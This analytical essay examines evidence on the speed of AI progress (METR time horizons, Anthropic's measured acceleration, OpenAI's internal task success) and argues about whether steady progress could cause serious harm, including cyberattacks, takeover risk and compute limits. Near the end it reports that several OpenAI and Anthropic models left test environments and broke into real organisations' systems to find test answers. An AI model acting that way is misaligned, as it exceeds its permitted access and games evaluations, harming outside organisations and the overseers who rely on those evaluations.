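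Estimates for single models are far less certain than the trend. Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the uncertainty was large again for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave its range as 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at METR's latest pace.

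The ranges widen because METR needs many failed tasks to locate a model's horizon, and the best models were failing very few. By May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

The result for Mythos still caused alarm. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that success half the time is a low bar and that the same tasks would still have been hard enough to test Mythos at 80% or 95% reliability. He added that Mythos was not far off the trend on the ECI, the broader measure. METR says that horizons at 50% and 80% have followed very similar trends, and that measuring at 99% would take many more tasks, all of them very short. This largely answers Marcus on the rate of progress on METR's tests, but not on whether anyone can rely on a model to finish a long job.

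In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added open-ended tasks and longer tasks, the latter of which allowed METR to report a time horizon of 27 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the open-ended work included designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, and nobody has an equally long series of measurements for tasks that depend on judgement.

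METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential trends in these areas, but the time horizons differed greatly in length. Rapid growth therefore does not seem limited to programming, though the long horizons may be.

METR also compared how well different curves fit the time horizons of models up to March 2025, and an exponential fit much better than a hyperbola. If runaway acceleration had begun by then, it was too weak to show in the time horizons.

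Revenue is a way to check for acceleration without relying on tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Todd pointed out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The apparent acceleration could therefore come from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, which raises overall growth even if neither company speeds up.

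Suppose one company's revenue is 90 and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another's is 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Something similar can happen to a capability index, because whichever company is ahead sets the frontier. If a faster-improving company takes the lead, the frontier advances faster even though no company has changed its pace.

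### Inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence that progress has sped up again comes from one company, Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was accelerating research there. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and forecasts for a future model, and they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR published its conclusions on November 5.

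METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and the other evidence it saw, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The earlier rate covers March 2024 to October 2025, so it already includes most of the 2024 speed-up, and the new speed-up is in addition to that.

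METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, though with great uncertainty, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, an 80% share means the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one without AI's help. At the low end of METR's range, where the rate has risen only 1.3-fold, AI would be adding less than a quarter of the old rate.

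In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates, saying that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and because a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees do. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait days for an experiment to finish.

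METR also thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs. Another cause was that Anthropic was catching up. Naam noted that it had started from behind, and a company in that position can copy what has already worked for its rivals.

Epoch AI's public scores suggest how large this effect is. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 was slightly ahead of every rival. Over that period, Anthropic gained 15.6 points while the frontier gained 12.5, so about a fifth of Anthropic's gain came from closing the gap.

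### Why unreleased models matter

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepted that the public models alone fit a milder account, in which progress jumped once at Mythos but had the same rate before and after. But Anthropic had three newer models that it had not released. The Indian Express lists them as Model 2, which finished training in July 2026, Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October).

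Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9, a small change given the margin of error. These models are more useful for showing whether progress jumped once or is continuing at a faster rate. After a single jump, later models should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. If they stay on a steeper trend instead, the rate has changed. These models also came after Anthropic had caught up with its rivals, so catching up is a poor explanation for any gains they made.

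Public charts can also lag behind actual progress. A company can use a new model in its own research for months before selling it, and if that model speeds up the research, outsiders see the effect only when later models are released. Epoch AI's straight line up to June 2026 and METR's finding of acceleration up to October can therefore both be right. If both are right, Fable 5.2's high score in November is to be expected.

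The drawback is that outsiders cannot rerun the tests. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it did so extensively. METR could disclose that material had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. It acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit the evidence together. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, whose statement ETV Bharat printed in full, defended withholding the details, saying they were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

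METR said its estimate could be too high because the AECI favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. It said the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates had risen again very recently, and because gains on the AECI had sometimes understated the models' real-world effect.

There are reasons to believe METR despite the redactions. Before seeing the data, it thought a large acceleration would be surprising because easy discoveries run out, and the data changed its mind. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though it accepts free use of their models. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration,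 so it was not repeating the company's account. The estimate of about a twofold acceleration seems credible for Anthropic over the past year, but it is much weaker evidence about the frontier as a whole because METR has not published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google.

### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Benchmarks use tasks that people have tidied up in advance. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often AI completes the tasks their own researchers give it, and these results are much less impressive than benchmark results. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

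These averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Work that looks finished can still contain errors that take people considerable effort to fix.

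The improvement since March is also hard to interpret. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of it may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Researchers who learn what agents do well will delegate more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the models are no better. They may also become more confident and delegate harder work, which lowers the rate.

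Naam used these data to criticize the best-known charts, including METR's. He calculated that AI succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Forecasters often convert ECI scores into time horizons, which produces horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

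METR had already acknowledged much of this gap. Its human testers are skilled but new to each task, and Naam reports an estimate that specialists who know the work could be up to ten times faster. METR has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. It warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem, so the remaining dispute is mostly about growth.

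Naam found slow growth at 80% reliability, but a rough calculation from OpenAI's two groups of tasks suggests that the result depends heavily on the reliability required. The calculation assumes that every task in a group takes the same time, about 2.8 hours in one group and 5.7 in the other, and fits the kind of logistic curve METR uses to estimate time horizons to the two groups' success rates.

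| Success rate required | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row is especially uncertain, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either group. Still, it may explain how the two sides can disagree over similar data. Agents improved a lot at long tasks they used to fail, but much less at finishing short ones reliably. On real work at OpenAI, progress at 50% reliability was slower than METR's 3.6 months per doubling but faster than the old rate of seven months, while at 80% reliability there was hardly any progress.

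The gap between benchmark and workplace also depends on reliability. At 50% reliability, METR's benchmark figure of 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's workplace figure of 2.2 hours, which is not much more than the tenfold difference between newcomers and specialists. At 80% reliability, Naam calculates that the gap is 33-fold.

Researchers' use of agents grew much faster than the agents' success rates. By October, each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Yet the researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Greater use of agents is a reason to expect faster progress, but it doesn't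 measure how fast progress is.

Naam's criticism does not apply to the speed of benchmark progress itself. Even if there has been no acceleration since 2024, the ECI frontier still rises by about 14 points a year, and time horizons on checkable tasks still double about every four months. The case for a further acceleration relies on evidence from one year at one company, most of which outsiders can't see, and on a single high public score. It may well be right, but it can be disputed in ways that the current speed can't.

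Dates projected from benchmarks are too early for real work. At METR's latest pace, a 12-fold gap adds about 13 months (3.6 doublings), and a 33-fold gap adds about 18 months. These delays assume that AI improves as fast on real work as on benchmarks, but OpenAI's figures suggest that it has been improving more slowly on real work.

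## The argument that a steady rate is enough

The case that AI could do serious harm soon without speeding up rests on four premises:

1. Some serious harms become possible at a certain level of AI capability, however AI gets there.
2. At the present rate of progress, AI will reach that level within a few years.
3. The rate will not fall much before then.
4. Defences, laws and institutions will not be ready by then.

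If all four hold, serious harm within a few years does not require progress to accelerate.

"That level" must mean the same thing throughout the argument, but its meaning can easily shift. AI may be close to the level at which it can run very damaging cyberattacks and much further from the level at which it could take control from governments. If premise 2 refers to the first level and premise 1 to the second, the two premises don't belong to the same argument. The measures of progress bear directly on premises 2 and 3, while premises 1 and 4 depend more on how each harm comes about and how quickly people respond to it.

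People who make the argument rarely state all four premises. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put two of them in one sentence, which 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) quotes. Amodei argued that if exponential progress continued (premise 3), AI was certain to surpass people at practically every task within a few years.

### Danger before superintelligence

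An older argument for premise 1 comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI. Researchers were debating "takeoff", the passage from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost everything). *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasts a "fast" takeoff, a breakthrough within a small group, with a "slow" one, a continuous acceleration spread across the economy. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expected somebody to build a slightly worse superintelligence first, which would already bring almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one.

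"Slow" was a poor word for this. Christiano counted a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* adds that a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date than an abrupt one.

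Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that it was growing more than tenfold a year. Suppose that training an AI to do all cognitive work takes 3,000 times as much effective compute as training one to do a fifth of it. At a steady tenfold a year, AI would go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it in about three and a half years, without any sudden jump.

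Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the heading of one section in Christiano's essay, "Slower takeoff means faster progress", was disingenuous. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written discussion of the essay, he objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from the present. The objection matters here because a five-year deadline also counts from the present, whereas the essay argues only that dangerous AI comes before superintelligence. This supports premise 1 but leaves premise 2 open. And since even the slow takeoff is "a continuous acceleration", the essay does not by itself show that a steady rate is enough.

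Serious harm might not require a dangerous machine. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental AI progress alone. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work and taxes, and that need shrinks as AI does more of the work. This version of premise 1 depends least on speed, but it is also the hardest to fit into five years, because institutions could take decades to stop serving people they no longer need.

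### What constant growth adds up to

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated how much research labour AI could supply if existing trends merely continued. The computing power available for running models, rather than training them, was growing about 2.5-fold a year. The cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year. A million tokens (fragments of words) from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model produced them for about four cents. Together, these trends meant that the number of copies companies could run grew 25-fold a year, while human research effort grew by less than 5%.

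The effect on the total is easy to underestimate. Suppose AI now contributes a thousandth as much research labour as people do, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that human effort grows by the full 5%:

| Years from now | Human labour | AI labour | Total | Growth of the total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.025 | 1.08 | 7% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.63 | 1.73 | 61% |
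| 3 | 1.16 | 15.6 | 16.8 | 870% |

AI labour grows at the same rate in every row. The total hardly moves at first and then jumps almost tenfold in a year, because AI labour starts as a tiny share of it. So science or the economy can accelerate sharply while AI itself grows at a steady rate. The starting figure is a guess, but even if AI's share were ten times smaller, the jump would come less than nine months later.

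From this, MacAskill and Moorhouse concluded that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. They listed new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies among the problems this would bring. They argued that human decision-making would struggle to keep up, but did not claim that faster progress would be worse overall.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison somewhat overstates the gap. They wrote that AI labour was growing more than 500 times as fast as human labour, which is roughly the ratio of a 2,400% annual increase to one of under 5%. But AI labour doubles every 2.6 months and human research effort about every 14 years, so the ratio of doubling times is nearer 65, which is still enormous. A more serious worry is whether a copy of a model counts as a researcher. The calculation counts each improvement in AI's efficiency as growth in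 AI labour but doesn't count better tools as growth in human labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected much less speed-up in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

In November 2026, Noah Smith wrote that an intelligence explosion might be no more dangerous than the rapid progress already under way, and might not even look different. Within about three years, AI had gone from failing at addition to solving problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an explosion. Smith also doubted that smoothly improving AI would have smooth effects. A technology usually does little until it is profitable to adopt, and then productivity in that line of work rises quickly for a short time. He supported this with research on electrification and computerised machinery. If AI follows this pattern, steady progress could produce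 abrupt changes in one line of work after another.

The argument needs only the claim that steady progress is dangerous, not the stronger claim that an explosion would be no more dangerous. Smith's example from mathematics can also be used against the argument, because AI became better than people at much of mathematics without doing serious harm. Being far above human level in one field is evidently not enough to reach the level that premise 1 refers to, or at least not in mathematics.

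Smith seems right that the general public couldn't tell steady progress from accelerating progress, but wrong that insiders couldn't. An employer who finds that a new model can do an accountant's job has no way to tell whether the developer's rate of progress has doubled. METR's staff, with access to unreleased models, could at least make an estimate.

*What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote whose speaker co-wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, takes an opposing view. The speaker called the essay's framework a correct way to think about AI's effects "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. This comes close to saying that extraordinary harm requires acceleration or some other break with the past. The speaker did not deny that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research.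 The disagreement is over premises 1 and 4, since the speaker thinks that AI's effects depend on much besides capability and that people have time to adapt.

### Is the level only a few years away?

Smith's dates don't settle premise 2. In September 2026, he wrote in his introduction to a guest post by Naam that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" whether or not an explosion came first. But 2040 was 14 years away, well beyond the five-year limit for near-term harm. In November he expected AI to become superhuman in most domains in "a fairly small number of years", which is more relevant, but he gave no calculation for it.

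In early 2026, Todd expected that "a mere continuation" of existing trends would probably bring "something like AGI and an intelligence explosion" in three to four years (2029 or 2030), and that an acceleration could bring them in one to two (2027 or 2028).

Christiano, who now leads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, spoke at the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety held in Toronto in November 2026. Extrapolating from progress since 2018, he said the world could have billions of AI systems by late 2030 that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster (BetaKit, 2026).

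This method uses impressions to compare what AI could do some years ago with what it can do now, then imagines another change of similar size. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used it in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, when AI could handle programming tasks of about an hour, and admitted that it was "a bit of a sloppy perspective". The method doesn't measure the change, so two people can use it and reach different conclusions. Its advantage is that it considers everything AI can do, which no benchmark does.

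At the current rate of 14 points a year, the ECI would rise by 56 points in four years. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 48 points higher than GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. If equal point gains represent roughly equal gains in capability, four more years at this rate would bring a larger advance than all the progress since GPT-4.

The time horizon is much more sensitive to the rate. If it started at 27 hours and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 140 working years by late 2030. If it doubled every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to early 2025, it would reach about one and a half working years. A system that could complete programming tasks of that length on half its attempts would be formidable, but it would clearly fall short of beating the best humans at everything. Christiano's four-year picture therefore seems to require the faster rate of recent years to continue,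 though not to increase.

Forecasts that assume a steady rate have lately been too cautious. Evans's *AIs behaving badly* slides, from the previous year's Hinton Lectures, used the seven-month doubling time and called month-long computer tasks "plausible by 2031". By November 2026, the same doubling time gave a date of mid-2028, and the newer doubling time gave late summer 2027. The word "plausible" may account for some of the difference by adding a safety margin, but much of it is because horizons grew faster than one doubling every seven months.

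Premise 2 looks weaker on real work. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the length of task that AI can complete has been doubling every 5 months at a 50% success rate and every 19 months at 80%. If those trends continued, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time after about two and a half years, but would take almost 15 years to complete them 80% of the time.

The second figure extrapolates a long way from seven months of shaky data, so it isn't a forecast. But it shows how much premise 2 depends on how reliable an AI system must be to cause a given harm. An attacker who can easily try again may need only one success in many attempts. A system that replaces an accountant must rarely fail, and the same would be true of a system trying to seize control if a single failed attempt would get it caught and shut down.

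Long tasks may also differ from short ones in more than length. Todd reports that many people expect an AI able to plan and correct its errors over weeks could soon do so over months, which would make horizons grow faster still. A reader replied that junior programmers who can finish a project of several weeks aren't necessarily ready to direct one that lasts years. If the reader is right, horizons might stall somewhere between several weeks and years, a range in which METR has hardly any tasks.

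### Does a steady path stay steady?

In Todd's forecast, steady progress ends in an intelligence explosion. If the explosion causes the harm, then acceleration is necessary, and steady progress only brings AI to the point where acceleration starts. The forecast would then show only that the acceleration need not have begun yet.

Whether a harm depends on acceleration comes down to whether it requires more or less capability than AI needs to run AI research by itself. A harm that requires less can occur while progress is still steady, even if an intelligence explosion follows a year later. Damaging cyberattacks are the most likely example, since an AI that can carry out a research programme without help can presumably also find and exploit flaws in software.

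Harms above that level are harder to classify, and they include the AI takeover that concerned Christiano most. Systems that outperform the best humans at everything would also outperform them at AI research. So on Christiano's four-year path, AI would become able to take over that research at some point before late 2030. Progress could then remain steady only if new discoveries got harder about as fast as the supply of AI researchers grew.

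AI progress may not accelerate. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated a roughly even chance that AI-driven software research would cause accelerating progress. In the alternative they described, the first automated researchers double the performance of the next generation, that generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, and later generations achieve even less, so the feedback loop fades out. In the September guest post, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Yet he still expected "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology".

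Naam's position is the most useful test of the argument because he expects fast progress without an explosion. If he is right, AI could still reach very high levels in a few years, and any harm that followed would not be caused by a runaway loop. The views of people who expect an explosion don't test the argument as well, because they think steady progress would start to accelerate before it got far. But a loop too weak to sustain itself needs a constantly growing supply of chips and money from outside, so premise 3 matters more on Naam's view.

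Christiano's shorter dates clearly do assume acceleration. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published a week after the lectures began, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three "on the current development trajectory". He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. The quoted phrase can mislead, because another year at METR's measured rate would take the time horizon from 27 hours to about 270, or roughly seven working weeks. That would be remarkable, but far short of AI that beats humans at almost everything.

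Christiano's forecasts depend partly on the automation of AI research. He said that AI had produced more mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning. According to 80,000 Hours, he therefore expects much faster gains in 2027 and 2028. He had earlier said, in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, that humanity might be unable to prevail against AI within six to 18 months, basing this on both the current pace and automation. None of these figures should count as evidence that a steady rate is enough.

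Christiano said the most important sentence in the lectures was that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", a period that falls between the one-year and four-year dates. He said that any number attached to this would be a subjective opinion. He also did not separate the risk that depends on automated research from the risk that would remain without it, and testing the argument that a steady rate is enough would require that separation.

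### Chips, power and money

Steady progress in AI capabilities has depended on inputs that multiply every year, and they can't keep multiplying forever. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing 4.5-fold a year up to early 2025, and better algorithms added another factor of three each year.

The closer the threshold is, the more progress can slow and still reach it soon. A task horizon of one working year is 6.2 doublings away, so it would be reached within five years even if doublings took nearly ten months each on average. That is slower than the seven months METR measured before the recent speed-up. In the next table, progress slows gradually instead. The first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later one takes longer than the one before.

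| Each doubling takes | Wait for a month-long task | Wait for a year-long task |
|---|---|---|
| The same time | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| 10% longer than the last | 10 months | 29 months |
| 20% longer | 11 months | 38 months |
| 30% longer | 12 months | 49 months |
| 40% longer | 13 months | 64 months |

Even a severe slowdown barely delays the month-long task, and the year-long task takes more than five years only in the last row. Todd's estimate of three to four years to AGI leaves much less room for a slowdown. AGI would miss a five-year deadline if the average rate of progress fell by 40% on the three-year estimate, or by only 20% on the four-year one. Premise 3 is therefore easy to satisfy for nearby thresholds but hard to satisfy for distant ones.

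Physical limits probably allow a few more years of growth in training runs. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in March 2025 that the largest runs could grow another 10,000-fold before reaching those limits, mainly the supply of electrical power. At 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years, until spring 2031. But the 4.5 figure is a rough estimate, and they cite a range of 1.5 to 11.8 for 2022 to 2024. At the top of that range, companies would reach the limits by the end of 2028.

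Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, also points to 2028 in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He expects a worldwide bottleneck in computing power at about that time, which is one reason he thinks AGI might come later than the trend implies. He argues that the bottleneck could slow progress more than people expect if better algorithms depend on having plenty of computing power to test them. On the current trend, AI would be able to do month-long tasks before a 2028 bottleneck and year-long tasks at about the same time, but most of what Todd and Christiano describe would come later.

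Computing power may already be getting scarce. Todd writes that its price had historically fallen by around 30% a year, but rose by 30% over about four months before his post. He wasn't sure whether this was a blip. The rise might also mean that AI had become more valuable, which would attract more investment in data centres.

The price of computing power affects how fast budgets have to grow. If the price falls 30% a year, using 4.5 times as much computing power each year multiplies the cost by about 3.2 annually. After three years, a training run that now costs $1 billion would cost about $31 billion. If prices stopped falling, it would cost about $91 billion.

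Revenue has so far kept pace with training costs. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year, roughly what the cheaper case requires, and Anthropic's grew much faster. Todd doubted that Anthropic could sustain its rate of early 2026, equivalent to 81-fold a year, because there weren't enough chips to serve that many customers. By November, Patel was asking Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Growth can slow a lot from these rates and still pay for larger training runs. Below about threefold a year, companies would have to spend a rising share of their revenue on training, find more outside money, or let the runs grow more slowly.

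These inputs also depend on one another. Investors pay for a bigger training run because the last one produced something customers wanted. If a very expensive model disappointed customers, money, chips and researchers could all become scarcer together, and progress would slow more than in a calculation that varies one input at a time. A long stretch of smooth growth is therefore weaker evidence of future growth than it seems, because it comes from a period when results kept attracting investment and doesn't show what would happen after a failure.

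Christiano accepted that the current pace can't last indefinitely, but he saw "really no evidence" of a slowdown in the next four years and thought it reasonably likely that progress would continue for ten more years before slowing. The estimates of power and computing supply make the ten-year figure look optimistic unless AI itself takes over much of the research. But he is probably right about the next two years, since nothing in the public figures for capability, power or revenue points to an imminent halt.

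MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario without a feedback loop illustrates the effect of a moderate slowdown. They assumed that over a decade, training compute grows 10,000-fold and algorithms improve about 1,000-fold, so effective compute grows fivefold a year on average. That is about 60% of the earlier pace, counted in doublings. If capability slowed in the same proportion, AI would reach year-long tasks in three years instead of just under two. Todd's three to four years would become five to six and a half, mostly outside the near term.

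A slowdown can also come too late to prevent harm. Todd suggested that Anthropic may have made Mythos with an unusually large increase in training compute, which it could not repeat at the same rate. Such a run brings forward capabilities that would otherwise have arrived later, and progress afterwards looks slow by comparison. But if the run has already made AI capable of causing some harm, that harm remains possible even if progress then slows.

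## Harms that depend on the level of capability

If the best AI systems stopped improving today, companies would keep selling them and people would keep finding uses for them. Any serious harm that followed would depend only on a level of capability that AI has already reached. Some other harms would follow only if AI kept improving at today's rate for a few more years. The rest would require AI progress to accelerate, or would take more than five years.

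If frontier AI stopped advancing, ordinary users and attackers would still get better tools. In *The Three AI Pills*, thezvi argued that people would keep learning to get more out of existing models, and that these alone would change the world about as much as the internet did, mostly for the better. Models that anyone can download would also catch up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model it tested, was four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks. If that gap held, by the middle of 2027 attackers could download a model as good at hacking as today's best, without the safeguards that companies build around their own models.

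### Software flaws and cyberattacks

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used AI to find two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. An attacker could use the flaws to read passwords from a web server's memory and sometimes to take control of the server. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which drew on WIRED's reporting, people had noticed some of the underlying weaknesses in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. A researcher at Wiz, which found the flaws independently, said no human attacker could have used them.

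AI didn't do this alone. Daniel Card, a security consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, said a person decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. Still, a weakness that had been harmless in practice became dangerous because the tools for exploiting it had improved, as we would expect of a harm that depends on the level of capability.

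Details of the PHP flaws leaked shortly before the PHP project released its fix on October 21. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Cloudflare, which shields websites from attack, saw thousands of attempts to exploit them in the ten hours before the announcement and millions soon after it. As a precaution, governments took sites offline, including 32 UK government services. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice on the flaws.

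Three weeks later, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins and no sign of mass exploitation. A working attack requires knowing how the target's copy of PHP arranges its memory, which an attacker can't easily find out without crashing PHP. People had also generated many of the attack programs in circulation with AI but lacked the expertise to make them work.

The few successful attacks were serious for the victims. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls in four countries. *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part, But its Just the Start* (Infosecurity Magazine) describes how the attacker in one network affiliated with the US government moved from the firewall to the staff directory and tried passwords on every account. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker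 News, 2026) describes a breach at a European government body, with signs that the attackers used AI agents. Thieves often use stolen passwords weeks or months later, so the full damage may not be known yet.

Governments mounted a national response in October 2026, but mostly to a danger that didn't materialise. The precautionary shutdowns probably disrupted more people than the attacks did. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been an emergency or an overreaction. It seems fair to count the break-ins as actual harm from AI-assisted discovery, and the feared wave of attacks as a near miss at most.

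AI's measured hacking ability has risen quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the time-horizon method to cybersecurity tasks, requiring an 80% success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024.

The next models were well above even the faster trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a 16-minute horizon under AISI's limits on how much text a model could generate. Doubling every 4.7 months would give an eight-hour horizon in August 2027. But by spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or a new trend, but either way the model would still have this ability if progress stopped.

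AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The network was small, nobody was defending it, and the models started with access to it, so the results are weak evidence of what the models could do against a well-run bank. They are more worrying for neglected systems, which are common. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that 73% of PHP installations run unsupported versions.

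AI agents have also broken into outside systems without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered another company's systems to look for the answers to their test. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no sign that its models were trying to cheat. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covers further cases from August.

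These intrusions affected a handful of organisations, and faulty test arrangements contributed to some of them. But they show that AI models can break into real systems, and that developers don't always keep this ability contained. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released that September, rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI as "low" instead of "very low", citing the uncertainty that such incidents had created.

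### Beginners in the laboratory

In biology, test scores can be a poor guide to practical ability. A researcher writing for METR (2026) noted that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Neither result shows that a beginner could do the physical laboratory work.

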